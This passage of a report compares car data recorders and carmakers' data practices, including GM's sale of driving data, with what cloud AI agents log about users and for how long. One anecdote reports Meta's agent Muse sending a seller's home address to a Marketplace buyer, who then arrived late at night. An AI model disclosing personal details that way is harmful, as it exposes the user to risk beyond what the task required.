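- the vehicle identification number, positions, speed and acceleration;
- when the autonomous function was active, when the supervisor approved an alternative manoeuvre, and what commands or information the vehicle received from outside;
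- the state of the software, safety systems, lights and power supply;
- weather, surroundings and the quality of the network connection.

The keeper must save these data when the supervisor intervenes, when an accident or near-accident occurs, when the vehicle changes lane or swerves unexpectedly, and when its operation is disrupted. The Federal Motor Transport Authority may demand the data to check that the vehicle is operating safely. The authority must delete its copy once it no longer needs the data for that purpose, and no later than three years after the vehicle goes out of service.

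### The common design

In all these systems, the car saves or sends a record when a particular event occurs, and lawmakers decide in advance at least the core of what the record contains. Most of the records stay in the vehicle until someone has a reason to read them.

| Record | What triggers it | Location | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU emergency call | A severe accident or the press of a button | Last three positions | Log kept for up to 13 hours |
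| EU crash recorder | A sudden change of speed, or an airbag or pedestrian protection system | None | None; later events can overwrite unlocked files |
| UN Regulation 157 recorder | A change of control, an emergency manoeuvre, a collision or a failure | Not required | Set by national or regional law |
| German section 63a | A change of control, a takeover request or a fault | Position at that moment | Six months, or three years after an accident |
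| German section 1g | An intervention, a near-accident, an accident or a disruption | Yes | The authority's copy goes at most three years after the vehicle leaves service |

What a car records depends on who will use the record. An emergency call identifies the car because rescuers have to find it, while the EU crash recorder leaves out the car's identity because researchers don't need it. Section 1g covers much more data and lets an authority request it, because that authority supervises vehicles that nobody inside is driving. Its triggers are also vaguer, since engineers may disagree about what counts as a near-accident.

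Fixed fields work when investigators know their questions in advance. A short list of measurements can show how fast the car was going, whether the driver braked and whether the airbag worked. But it can't show that a car mistook a cyclist's reflection in a shop window for a second cyclist, because nobody thought to include a field for that.

### Robotaxis and camera-equipped fleets

Companies developing automated driving need to find unexpected mistakes, so they keep camera images and other sensor data. Engineers can use this data to replay a scene and test how new software would handle it. AI providers face a similar problem when they look for unfamiliar kinds of misuse in agent logs.

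Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has shown how detailed these recordings can be. It began releasing a dataset for outside researchers in 2019, and a version described in 2020 contains 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each. The scenes combine images from five cameras with measurements from five laser scanners, so they show the street and the people on it. Waymo blurred faces and licence plates before publishing the images. The new US crash recorder will also cover 20 seconds, but it will have to store only a few series of numbers.

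Waymo also has cameras inside its cars. It has told riders that it uses them for tasks such as checking that the cabin is clean and finding lost property, and that the microphones are on only when a rider is talking to its support staff. Tesla asks owners for permission to collect short video clips from their cars' cameras to improve its driver-assistance software. It says it doesn't link these clips to an owner or car unless they come from a safety event such as a crash.

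These purposes are much broader than recording a crash. A clip of an ordinary street may help engineers, so whether something went wrong is no longer a clear test of which data are worth keeping. The data also leave the car, and they show people, including pedestrians, who never consented. A company can still be selective, such as by uploading only scenes that were difficult for its software, but it can also change what it selects after the car is on the road.

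California's Vehicle Code requires an autonomous vehicle to capture its sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision and to preserve the data for three years afterwards. As is usual for safety records, a crash triggers the requirement and the period is fixed, but the data are far richer than those from a conventional recorder. The rule does not require a company to keep video of every uneventful trip.

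The US also requires companies to report certain crashes if automated driving or advanced driver assistance was in use within 30 seconds beforehand, under a NHTSA standing order amended in June 2025. Companies must report the most serious crashes, such as those involving a death, within five days of learning about them. Less serious crashes of automated vehicles can go into a monthly report. Companies must also state what evidence exists, such as video or crash recorder data, but they don't have to send NHTSA a continuous recording of the fleet.

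Police have sought the recordings too. In a training document that the news site Motherboard published in 2022, the San Francisco Police Department told officers that autonomous vehicles record their surroundings continuously and could provide leads. In 2023 Bloomberg reported finding nine search warrants for Waymo footage in San Francisco and in Maricopa County, Arizona. In one case, detectives investigating the killing of an Uber driver wanted footage from Waymo cars they had noticed passing near the scene.

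Waymo says it reviews each demand, requires valid legal process and tries to narrow overly broad requests. These checks protect people against casual requests, but police can still use a valid warrant to get any relevant footage the company has kept. In the Uber case, the footage might have helped to catch a killer, but the same cameras would also have filmed everyone else on the street. An ordinary crash recorder in one of those cars would have been little use to the detectives, because it has no camera and driving past a crime does not trigger it.

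## Have the limits on car data held in practice?

The largest known failure involves General Motors (GM), which collected driving data to run a service for its customers, kept the data for years and sold it to companies that rate drivers for insurers. American authorities have settled three cases against GM over these sales. Their court papers describe in unusual detail the formal protections that existed and why they did not work.

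### How GM came to sell its drivers' data

GM's OnStar service can summon an ambulance after a crash or give a driver directions. From 2016 it also included Smart Driver, an app feature that gave people feedback on habits such as hard braking. To run these services, GM collected customers' names, addresses, driving behaviour and car locations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, found that GM recorded some cars' locations every three seconds, or 1,200 times in an hour's drive.

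An ambulance crew needs only a car's latest position, yet GM appears to have kept all its driving data since 2016, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). In 2020 it began selling data to the brokers LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk Analytics, which were developing driver ratings for car insurers. The sales brought in about $20 million and stopped in March 2024, when the New York Times exposed them. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* puts the number of drivers at nearly 10.3 million, so GM earned about two dollars per driver.

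Under the EDPB's model for insurance, the insurer would have received a monthly score, and any intermediary handling the raw data would not have known the drivers' names. GM instead sent the brokers names and driving events together. Smalley (2026), in *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data*, reports that insurers could then see when each of a driver's trips began and ended, how often the driver braked or accelerated hard, and whether the driver broke the speed limit.

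Verisk's contract barred GM from sending precise locations, so GM had to strip them out. LexisNexis received the GPS position of each driving event, including where the driver switched off the engine. This showed where people parked, whether at home, at a clinic or at a place of worship. LexisNexis never used these positions in its ratings. When investigators asked GM why it had sent precise locations to one broker and not the other, GM answered that the contracts required it.

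GM sold the data despite telling Californians in its privacy notice that it did not sell data on their behaviour or location. The opt-out it offered did not change what it sent to the two brokers. Since at least 2019, its internal privacy policy had required staff to respect the purpose of collection, delete data they no longer needed and assess the risks of new uses, but GM could not produce a written assessment of the decision to sell. When California's privacy agency asked the company in 2023 what it did with driving and location data, GM mentioned recipients such as emergency responders, but not the brokers.

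Consent gave drivers little protection either. According to Oregon's account, quoted in Hundal (2026), *GM Allegedly Spied On Drivers And Sold Their Data*, most people joined Smart Driver at a dealership, through a single process that also enrolled them in OnStar. Sales staff earned bonuses based partly on enrolments, and in many cases they allegedly accepted the terms for customers. The OnStar app also showed more than 370,000 drivers as not enrolled when they were. GM later removed these drivers from the programme without telling them about the mistake, and left their data with the brokers and insurers.

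Some insurers used the data to raise premiums or refuse cover, though it may not have been good evidence of how safely people drove. A careful driver brakes hard when a child runs into the road, and a count of hard stops does not distinguish that driver from someone who follows too closely. Although GM passed on far more data than its own services required, insurers may still have lacked what they needed to judge a driver fairly.

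### What the authorities obtained

The FTC announced its case against GM in January 2025 and finalised its order on 14 January 2026, according to Parker Poe's *FTC Finalizes Order Alleging Improper Collection and Sale of Geolocation Data* (2026). For five years, GM may not disclose location or driving behaviour to consumer reporting agencies, which compile reports on people for insurers and lenders. For 20 years, it needs drivers' express consent to collect, use or share data from connected cars, with exceptions such as emergencies. GM must also let people obtain their data, ask for its deletion and, if the car has the necessary technology, switch off precise location tracking. The order carried no fine, but each later breach can cost GM up to $51,744.

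California's case matters more for data minimisation, because it was the state's first attempt to enforce that rule. The rule took effect only in January 2023, so for about the first three years of the sales GM was bound by its own policy but not by this law. The state alleged three breaches:

- GM kept driving and location data after OnStar and Smart Driver had stopped needing it.
- It sold Californians' data for insurance ratings, although California forbids insurers to set premiums using driving data.
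- It gave LexisNexis parking locations that had no use in rating drivers.

These are fairly easy cases of unnecessary data, partly because GM had told customers specifically what the data was for. The state goes further on purpose limitation, arguing that even if GM had disclosed the insurance use, rating drivers would probably not have been compatible with providing a connected car service. Loeb & Loeb's *Unpacking California's Record CCPA Settlement with GM Over Connected Vehicle Data Sales* therefore sees the case as treating purpose limitation as a restriction on how companies use data, not just a duty to disclose it. If courts accept this reading, a company can't justify every new use by adding it to its privacy policy.

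No court has yet had to decide the point. GM settled for $12.75 million without admitting liability, and a judge approved the settlement on 12 May 2026, four days after the state filed its complaint. The Napa County Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026) gives GM 180 days from formal notice of the judgment to delete the driving data it had kept, which puts the deadline in November 2026 at the earliest. GM may ask customers for permission to keep their data, but must treat no answer within 30 days as a refusal. It also needs separate consent for each unrelated service that uses driving data, and must send the state four annual reports on its privacy assessments.

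The exceptions are broad. GM may keep old driving data if it needs the data for legal claims, vehicle diagnostics, safety investigations or warranties, or for research to improve or develop its products. "Developing products" is as vague a purpose as "improving safety". GM must remove identifying details before giving research data to outsiders, but the research exception does not require this for internal work and sets no time limit. France's CNIL, by contrast, asks for drivers' consent to such research and considers three years a proportionate limit.

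Deletion is even weaker for the copies GM has already sold. Before GM can do business with a former buyer again, the buyer must confirm that it has received GM's instruction to delete the data, but not that it has deleted the data. The California Attorney General announced a five-year ban on sales to consumer reporting agencies, but the judgment allows such sales if the driver consents.

In a third settlement, on 29 October 2026, GM agreed to pay $220 million to 36 states. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (2026) says GM must now get clear permission before collecting or sharing driving and location data. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors* adds that the company must accept regular internal and external assessments of its privacy programme and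 oversight of its dealers. GM replied that it had ended Smart Driver in 2024 and that the agreement reinforced steps it had already taken. A lawsuit by Texas continues.

It is unclear whether these sums will deter others. White & Case's *California announces landmark US $12.75 million CCPA settlement with General Motors* quotes a Californian enforcement official's warning that fines "could become a cost of doing business if they're not higher." California had asked both General Motors and OnStar to pay $2,663 for each violation of its privacy law, or $7,988 if the violation was intentional. Even at the lower rate, one violation for each of 200,000 drivers would have come to more than $500 million from each company. California's penalty was smaller than GM's nationwide revenue from the sales, but with the 36 states' settlement included, GM will pay more than eleven times what it earned from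 them.

The law firm DLA Piper sensibly warns against reading too much into California's case. The state combined minimisation with more familiar charges, such as misleading customers, and the facts were unusually clear because GM had denied selling the data it sold. A case against a company that told the truth but kept too much data would test the rule better. The authorities learned of the sales from a newspaper, even though one of them had already asked GM about its data. Regulators can't easily see what a company does with data on its own servers.

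### Other car companies

Other carmakers besides GM also sold data. In July 2024, US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey told the FTC that Honda had shared data from 97,000 cars with Verisk for $25,920, or about 26 cents a car, and that Hyundai had shared data from 1.7 million cars for a little over $1 million.

California's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500 in March 2025 for demanding more personal information than it needed from people who wanted to opt out of the sale of their data. Honda's website privacy controls also made refusing harder than accepting, and the company shared data with advertising companies without the required contracts.

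In 2022, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the car-sharing company Ubeeqo €175,000 for collecting a rented car's position every 500 metres and keeping the history for three years after a customer's last activity. The same year, the data protection authority of Lower Saxony fined Volkswagen €1.1 million over a test car whose cameras filmed the surrounding traffic. The car had no signs telling other road users about the filming, and Volkswagen had not assessed the privacy risks beforehand or signed the required contract with the firm that drove the car. The authority did not object to the research itself.

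### What a blurred position protected

A leak at Volkswagen was close to a natural experiment on data precision. Cariad, the group's software company, collected data from electric cars to improve batteries and charging. In December 2024, the magazine Der Spiegel and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, revealed that a configuration error had left data from about 800,000 cars accessible to outsiders for months. The club had told Cariad before publication, and Cariad fixed the error.

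The data included precise positions for some 460,000 cars. Positions were accurate to about ten centimetres for Volkswagens and Seats, but only to about ten kilometres for Audis and Skodas. Der Spiegel used the precise data to trace the movements of two German politicians. Cariad said it had pseudonymised the data and that an outsider had to get past several security measures and combine different data sets to identify individuals. But the hackers were able to do that, and for many cars they also found the owner's contact details.

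The Volkswagen positions were accurate to ten centimetres, enough to show which parking space a car was in, and so which house or clinic the driver was probably visiting. The same security failure revealed much less about Audi and Skoda drivers, because their positions were accurate only to ten kilometres, which shows little more than the town. If Cariad could study Audi batteries with rough positions, it is hard to see why it needed precise ones for Volkswagens, unless it used the two sets of data for different work.

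### Tesla's camera images

Tesla's promise covered who would see its customers' recordings and whether viewers could tell whose they were. In April 2023, Stecklow, Cunningham and Jin reported in *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars* (Reuters) that groups of employees had shared recordings on the company's internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Former employees described a video of a naked man approaching a car and another of a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. Many of the people who viewed recordings were labelling objects in them to train Tesla's driver-assistance software.

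Tesla had told customers that camera recordings "remain anonymous and are not linked to you or your vehicle". But seven former employees told Reuters that the software they used at work could show where a recording was made, which might reveal where the owner lived. The evidence is limited because only about a dozen of the more than 300 former employees Reuters contacted answered its questions, all anonymously. None had kept the images, so the reporters could not see them. Some said they had only seen colleagues share recordings for work.

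Tesla's labelling staff need to look at images, so the company could not deny them access. It could have hidden the location, let each person see only the clips assigned to them, and blocked copying into chats. The CNIL's later advice on restricting and recording staff access is closely relevant to this problem.

Tesla's parked cars used to film people who merely walked past. Tesla changed the software after an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, which ended in February 2023. By default, a parked car now reacts only when someone touches it, flashes its headlights to show that it is filming, and saves no more than ten minutes of footage, which stays in the car unless the owner chooses otherwise. Passers-by can therefore avoid most of this filming without relying on anyone's restraint.

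### How easily vehicle data lead back to a person

Removing names from location data is a weak protection, though companies often offer it as an answer to privacy concerns. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people. The records showed, hour by hour, which antenna had handled a person's calls and messages. The researchers picked a few random points, each a place and a time, from one person's record, then counted how many people in the data set had records matching all of them. Four points were enough to single out 95% of people, and two were enough for more than half.

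Making the records less precise helped little. The share of people who were unique fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so making records ten times coarser reduced it by only about a fifth. A person's combination of home town, workplace and weekend trips can still be unusual when the locations are imprecise. Positions in the Volkswagen leak that were accurate only to ten kilometres hid which building a driver visited, but a long series of them might still match only one car.

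To name the person behind a unique record in a data set, someone has to know a few of that person's whereabouts from another source, such as social media posts or a work calendar, and match them to the record. This is seldom difficult for a commuter's car, and the CNIL laboratory's work on brokers' location data has shown that the risk is real.

In 2021, Ali Farzanehfar, Florimond Houssiau and de Montjoye tested some critics' suggestion that people might be harder to find in a much larger data set. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, they measured how uniqueness fell as a data set grew and extrapolated to a country of 60 million people. They estimated that four points would still single out 93% of people. Their mathematical lower bound was 22% with four points and 87% with five.

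Sensor readings can identify a driver even without location data. In *Automobile Driver Fingerprinting*, published in 2016, Miro Enev and colleagues had 15 people drive the same car, first through set manoeuvres in a parking lot and then on a loop of about 50 miles around Seattle. They recorded readings from the car's internal network, including the brake pedal, steering and engine. They trained software on part of each person's driving and tested whether it could identify the driver from the rest. With all the sensors and 90% of the data for training, it was right every time. With enough training data, readings from the brake pedal alone were often sufficient.

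This was a favourable test, because the software had only 15 known drivers to choose from, and all of them drove the same car on the same route. It does not show that a company could pick an unknown driver out of millions by their braking. A car maker may have an easier task, since it usually needs only to tell apart the two or three people who share a family car. In a 2016 study, David Hallac and colleagues used Audi data from ordinary roads to try to identify a driver from a single turn. They reached about 77% accuracy with two candidates and 50% with five, compared with 50% and 20% by guessing.

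Speed data can also reveal a destination. Xianyi Gao and colleagues showed in *Elastic Pathing* (2014) that someone who knows where a trip started can match the changes in speed to the bends, junctions and speed limits on a map. Their method came within 500 metres of the destination in roughly a fifth to a quarter of trips. An insurer knows its customers' addresses, so leaving out GPS does not fully hide where they go. Sending only a monthly score protects them much better, because the score does not contain the sequence of speeds.

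### Promises and equipment

The limits that failed mostly depended on a company's restraint after the data had reached its servers. GM could break its rules on how data was used and when it was deleted without changing anything in the car, and Tesla's staff could ignore a promise of anonymity because their software still displayed the location. The limits that held had removed detail from the data beforehand. Verisk never received precise positions from GM, and the leaked files did not contain the exact spaces where Audis had parked. The same reasoning supports the EU's ban on wireless access to crash recorders.

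There is less evidence that limits built into a car's equipment work than that companies' promises fail, because a limit that works produces no scandal to investigate. Equipment can also change. According to the FTC, GM increased the data it collected through OnStar over time, eventually including precise location, and carmakers can now alter many settings remotely. Drivers are better protected if someone outside the company checks the limit, as approval authorities do for Europe's emergency call system.

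## What do AI agents record about users, and for how long?

An AI agent that runs in the cloud creates most of its records on a company's servers, whereas GM's driving data had to leave the car before GM could sell it. Some of the agent's records last no more than 30 days, others last up to seven years, and many stay until someone deletes them.

### The records from one booking

The user could book the same work trip with ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for multi-step tasks. Its cloud browser runs on a remote computer, so it can keep working after the user closes the laptop.

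The agent first searches the mailbox the user has connected to ChatGPT. It finds the client's invitation and the colleague's message about the operation, and both can become part of the conversation. It then opens a hotel's website. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent by default asks before it visits a new site, and asks again in the chat before it makes a payment. If the hotel requires a login, the user types the password into a secure form that the model can't see. ChatGPT doesn't store the password, but the browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears it. Anyone who gained control of that browser could use the hotel account without knowing the password.

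Some agents also take screenshots. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has withdrawn, used them to find buttons and notice errors. A screenshot captures whatever is on the page, so one of a payment form might include the user's home address as well as the button the agent needed. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the product took no screenshots while the user was controlling the browser.

By the time the itinerary arrives, an agent may have left nine kinds of record:

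| Record | In this booking | Who may hold a copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | The request, with dates and preferences | Model provider, employer |
| Files and emails opened | The invitation and the message about the operation | Mail company, model provider, employer |
| Tool calls | The mailbox search, the hotel search, the purchase | Model provider, employer, the services that the agent called |
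| Screenshots | The hotel's booking and payment pages | Whichever company runs the browser |
| Model output | The itinerary and any messages the agent sent | Model provider, employer, recipients |
| Approvals | The user's agreement to the payment | Model provider, employer |
| Errors | A failed payment or a search for the wrong date | Model provider, the developer's monitoring service |
| Memory entries | A note that the user likes aisle seats | Model provider, or the company that built the agent |
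| Safety scores | An automated judgement of whether the session broke the provider's rules | Model provider |

Two agents that make the same booking can leave these records with different companies. If an employer builds its own agent with Anthropic's computer-use tool, the employer's systems capture and store the screenshots, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Customers also handle storage for Anthropic's memory tool. If the employer uses Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic normally runs the sessions and holds their transcripts. If the employer reaches a model through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several companies, Amazon is the data processor.

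The user's own device may hold only a small part of the record. ChatGPT's Mac app can store chat titles on the computer, but it uploads any file the user attaches to a regular chat, according to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*. OpenAI's newer always-on agents, called dots, each have their own computer in the cloud, according to the company's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

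### How developers trace an agent

One request can set off dozens of steps, so when an agent makes a mistake, its developers need to find the step that went wrong. They often use a trace, which is a record of one task divided into timed steps called spans. The booking might produce one span for the whole task and, inside it, separate spans for the mailbox search, each model call and the payment.

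Many developers produce traces with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording how software runs. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names of details such as the model, tool, error type and amount of text processed, so different companies' monitoring products can read the same trace. As of 2025, the conventions called for leaving prompts and responses out of traces unless the developer chose to include them.

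A trace without message content is the closest thing an agent has to a crash recorder's fixed fields. It could show that the agent searched the mailbox at 10:02, that the search took three seconds and that the first payment failed, without including any of the colleague's message. But it couldn't show that the agent bought a ticket for the wrong day because it misread "next Friday" in the invitation. A developer who needs to explain that mistake has a good reason to turn on content capture, and the trace may then contain another copy of the emails.

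Another company may also hold the traces. Anthropic offers a test version of a feature that exports them to a monitoring service the customer chooses. That service's rules on access and deletion then apply to the exported traces instead of Anthropic's.

### How long companies keep the records

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that saved chats stay until the user deletes them, after which OpenAI normally has 30 days to erase them. Anthropic (2025) introduced a five-year retention period for consumers who let it train models on their chats. Businesses and software developers have different terms, many of which concern the API, the interface through which a customer's own software calls a model. Developers who use Bedrock must also follow the settings in *Data retention*, published by Amazon's cloud company, AWS.

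| Record | Company | How long | As of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saved ChatGPT chats | OpenAI | Until the user deletes them or an employer's retention policy removes them | November 2026 |
| Deleted ChatGPT chats | OpenAI | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and chats already stripped of identity | November 2026 |
| Temporary ChatGPT chats | OpenAI | Up to 30 days | November 2026 |
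| Screenshots from the withdrawn ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 90 days | September 2026 |
| Logs of deleted ChatGPT memories | OpenAI | Up to 30 days | June 2026 |
| API logs for detecting abuse | OpenAI | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs them to prevent harm | November 2026 |
| Data stored by the API's agents feature | OpenAI | Until the customer deletes it | November 2026 |
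| Consumer chats that the user allows for training | Anthropic | Five years | 2025 |
| Deleted chats in business products | Anthropic | Up to 30 days | November 2025 |
| API prompts and responses | Anthropic | Not kept by default, except 30 days for its strongest models | November 2026 |
| Claude Managed Agents transcripts | Anthropic | Until the customer deletes them | November 2026 |
| Business transcripts of agents on users' machines | Anthropic | Six years, unless the customer sets another period | November 2026 |
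| Chats flagged for breaking the rules | Anthropic | Text up to two years, safety scores up to seven | July 2026 |
| Prompts and responses on Bedrock | AWS | From nothing to 30 days or more, depending on the model and settings | June 2026 |

Even a customer who reads the documentation closely may be unsure which retention period applies. Anthropic says it doesn't keep API conversations by default, but it labels the 30-day option in its settings "Standard data retention". A business with no special arrangement would need to check its settings and contract to be sure.

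OpenAI separates its API records by purpose. It uses abuse monitoring logs to enforce its rules, and these can contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. A second store, called "application state", holds data that a feature saves to do its work. Under the default settings of the Responses API, OpenAI may keep the same response in both stores, for up to 30 days in the abuse monitoring logs and at least 30 days in application state. Separating records this way makes purpose limitation easier to check, because a company can give each store its own deletion date and list of staff who may open it. The CNIL recommends something similar for databases of car locations.

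Agent records can outlast ordinary chats. After a user deleted a chat, OpenAI allowed itself 90 days to erase ChatGPT agent's screenshots, instead of the usual 30. OpenAI gives no separate figure on its help page for the cloud browser that took over this work, and says only that the user's ordinary data settings apply to information from websites. A user therefore can't easily tell whether the 90-day period still applies.

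The six-year period covers transcripts that business customers can retrieve through Anthropic's Compliance API, a tool for auditing how staff use its products. The transcripts include sessions run on employees' computers in Claude Code, a programming agent. Six years may suit a bank with legal duties to keep records, but it is a long default for everyone else. Germany requires cars to delete their records of whether the driver or the automated system was in control after six months if there was no accident.

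OpenAI gave employers much less detail about ChatGPT agent. Its compliance logs contained the conversation but left out individual actions, such as what the agent did on its virtual computer. An employer investigating why the agent had paid for the wrong hotel might have had the request and the final answer, but not the steps between them. Such a log may contain too little to count as adequate for an audit under data minimisation.

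Employers can't always choose a short period, either. OpenAI states in its entry in the app directory of Slack, a workplace messaging service, that the minimum retention period for a ChatGPT workspace is 90 days, although it removes deleted conversations within 30 days. A law firm that needs its staff's chats for only two weeks would have to make sure someone deleted them.

Anthropic keeps a flagged chat for up to two years and its safety score for up to seven. Automated systems can flag a harmless chat by mistake, for example when a novelist asks how a character might poison someone. The score may then remain after the text that could show the mistake has been deleted. The EDPB's insurance model can also leave a score without the data needed to check it.

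A user can also extend a retention period without meaning to. Anthropic keeps data linked to feedback, such as a click on the thumbs-down button, for five years. Someone who clicks it because the agent mishandled a medical appointment may cause Anthropic to keep that exchange longer than most others.

An agent may copy a fact from a chat and store it separately as a memory. OpenAI warns ChatGPT users that deleting the chat doesn't necessarily delete the memory. Rojas (2026) notes in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* that, according to OpenAI's instructions, old chats remain even after a user deletes the memory summary and turns memory off. If the user later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats.

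### What zero data retention leaves out

Zero data retention means the provider doesn't store a customer's prompts and responses after processing them, apart from stated exceptions. Anthropic's API customers must request it through its sales team, and OpenAI must approve each customer for it. Anthropic doesn't offer it on its consumer plans.

For a simple request under this arrangement, the customer's software sends text, the model answers, and the provider stores neither the text nor the answer, though some technical data may remain temporarily. For example, OpenAI may keep the model's intermediate calculations for a prompt in encrypted form for up to 24 hours so that the model doesn't have to repeat them.

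An agent usually needs features that save something between steps, and many of these fall outside the arrangement:

- **Hosted agents.** Anthropic's Managed Agents and OpenAI's agents feature both store data until the customer deletes it. Anthropic makes an exception for customers that host the agents themselves.
- **Files.** Both companies keep files uploaded through their file services until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set.
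- **Running code.** If Anthropic runs code for an agent, it may keep data from that workspace for up to 30 days.
- **Large batches of requests.** Anthropic keeps these for 29 days.
- **Outside services.** Neither company's arrangement controls what a hotel website or another outside service keeps.
- **Certain models.** Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its strongest models unless it expressly agrees otherwise.
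- **Suspected abuse.** Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier identifies as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review them.

A company can avoid several of these exceptions by running the agent's tools on its own machines. Anthropic's zero data retention covers tools for controlling a computer, editing files and storing memory in the customer's own systems. The model provider then stores less, but the company may still have the screenshots, files and memory entries on its servers, since zero data retention applies only to the provider's copy.

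Anthropic doesn't block customers with a zero data retention arrangement from using features that store data, so a developer who adds file uploads to the travel agent could lose that protection for those files without seeing an error message. For customers that handle medical records under the US health privacy law HIPAA, Anthropic's API rejects requests for most features that their arrangement doesn't cover. The same kind of block would make zero data retention more dependable.

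If a Bedrock customer sets its retention mode to "none", AWS refuses requests to any model that requires retention, and the customer can stop its own staff from changing the setting. Telling the Responses API on Bedrock not to store an answer is a weaker protection. With some models, AWS may still keep data for safety review, and the customer can't retrieve that data.

### Text on any subject

A car maker can list in advance what its sensors will record, so the EDPB could write separate rules for location, fingerprints and evidence of driving offences. An agent's records, however, consist largely of free text and images, and neither the provider nor the user can know what an email will contain until the agent opens it. An agent asked to book a hotel may, for example, open an email that mentions a colleague's health and add that health data to its records.

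Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech warns that an agent reading a user's inbox also reads what friends and family wrote, even if they never agreed to it (quoted in Grantham-Philips, 2026, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*). Passengers in a connected car are in a similar position, although the car's records don't usually include their personal correspondence.

Text is also harder to make less precise than location data. A company can round a car's position to ten kilometres and still learn something about battery use in that area, but there is no equivalent setting for an email about a colleague's operation. Software could remove names or replace the message with a summary, but a summary such as "colleague unavailable for medical reasons" still reveals most of what was private.

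Short notes about a user can cover almost anything. OpenAI's examples of memories in Atlas, a browser it has since retired, included that a user was collecting vegetarian recipes and planning a trip to Big Sur, California. Neither is especially sensitive, but the same function could as easily record that a user was comparing divorce lawyers.

### Copies in several companies

AI agents often have to share data to do their jobs. A hotel can't accept a booking without the guest's name, and an agent can't search a mailbox without exchanging data with the mail company. GM also shared driving data, but it could have provided its emergency and navigation services without selling that data to brokers.

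Developers increasingly connect agents to such services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI systems to other software. In *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, advises users to review these connections regularly because each one is likely to have its own privacy practices. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* raises the related concern that agents will store people's data across services and beyond those people's reach.

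Companies may give different accounts of who holds the same data. In June 2026, AWS said it shared prompts and responses for two of Anthropic's strongest models with Anthropic for safety purposes. By November, Anthropic said that data retained from AWS's Bedrock service stayed within the cloud provider's environment. The policy may have changed in between, but a customer who had read only one of these statements could have been wrong about which company held the data.

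Deleting these records is therefore much harder than pressing a button in a car. If the traveller deletes the ChatGPT conversation about the trip, OpenAI normally erases the chat within 30 days, but a separate memory about aisle seats and an itinerary that ChatGPT saved as a file may remain. The cloud browser may still be signed in to the hotel's website. The hotel has its booking record, and if the employer's developers traced the task, their monitoring service may have part of the conversation.

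According to OpenAI, disconnecting a mailbox stops ChatGPT from reading it in future but leaves the data ChatGPT has already used in the conversation. The remote unlinking that the CNIL recommends for cars is therefore only one of several steps needed to remove a user's data from an agent.

A company's deletion policy can't erase what its agent has already told other people. In September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, as Grantham-Philips reports. Robb had given Muse permanent permission to use a profile that listed his home as the pickup address. Muse accepted an offer and sent the buyer the address, and the buyer turned up outside late at night. The buyer would still know where Robb lives even if Meta deleted every log of the sale.

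## Which vehicle rules fit agent logs?

An agent keeps a log partly so that the user can finish an interrupted booking, correct a mistake or settle a complaint. If these were the only reasons to keep the log, most of the vehicle rules would apply to it with some changes.

Public bodies have begun to say what those changes should be. The most detailed advice is the AEPD's guidance of February 2026, which addresses organisations that use agents but not people who use them at home. CIANum, France's council on AI and digital technology, published the note *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* in July 2026, and it is available on the CNIL's website. *Data protection and privacy risks* is part of a report on agents by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

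### Filtering on the user's device

A small computer in a car can turn braking data into a score, but an agent usually relies on a large model that runs on its provider's servers, so the whole task can rarely run on the user's device. A filter on the device can still hold back some of the user's data, so that the provider never receives it and can't log it.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minim*, built such a filter for agents that work with what is on a screen. It uses the accessibility tree, a structured list of the screen's text, buttons and fields that many agents read instead of a screenshot. The filter scores every item on the screen for how sensitive it is and how much the task needs it. It removes items the task doesn't need, replaces text that is needed but sensitive with a placeholder, and passes on the rest. For example, if a user asks an agent to answer an email while a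 notification is showing a login code, the agent can read the email, but the code stays on the device.

In 662 test cases, the filter passed on about 12% of the items. It kept 95% of the items relevant to the task, including 99% of the relevant buttons and fields. It exposed about a tenth as much sensitive information unrelated to the task as the full screen would have. General-purpose language models given the same scoring job exposed two to three times as much of this information as the filter did.

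These results are promising but incomplete. Yu and colleagues counted the items left after filtering, not the tasks an agent then completed, and one missing item can make a task fail. They also treated each screen separately, although an agent may learn a lot by combining harmless-looking parts of fifty screens.

### Sending an answer instead of the data

An insurer can price a policy from a driving score without seeing the journeys behind it. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tried the same approach with fitness tracker data in *AskWearables*.

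When someone asks how last night's sleep compared with usual, a language model that can't see the stored data translates the question into a query with a fixed format. Ordinary, tested code then runs the query and returns only as much detail as the question needs: a simple flag, a range, exact values or, as a last resort, the raw data. The agent receives a short summary instead of six weeks of heart rates. The system also writes a receipt for each answer and each refusal, and links the receipts together so that changes to any of them can be detected.

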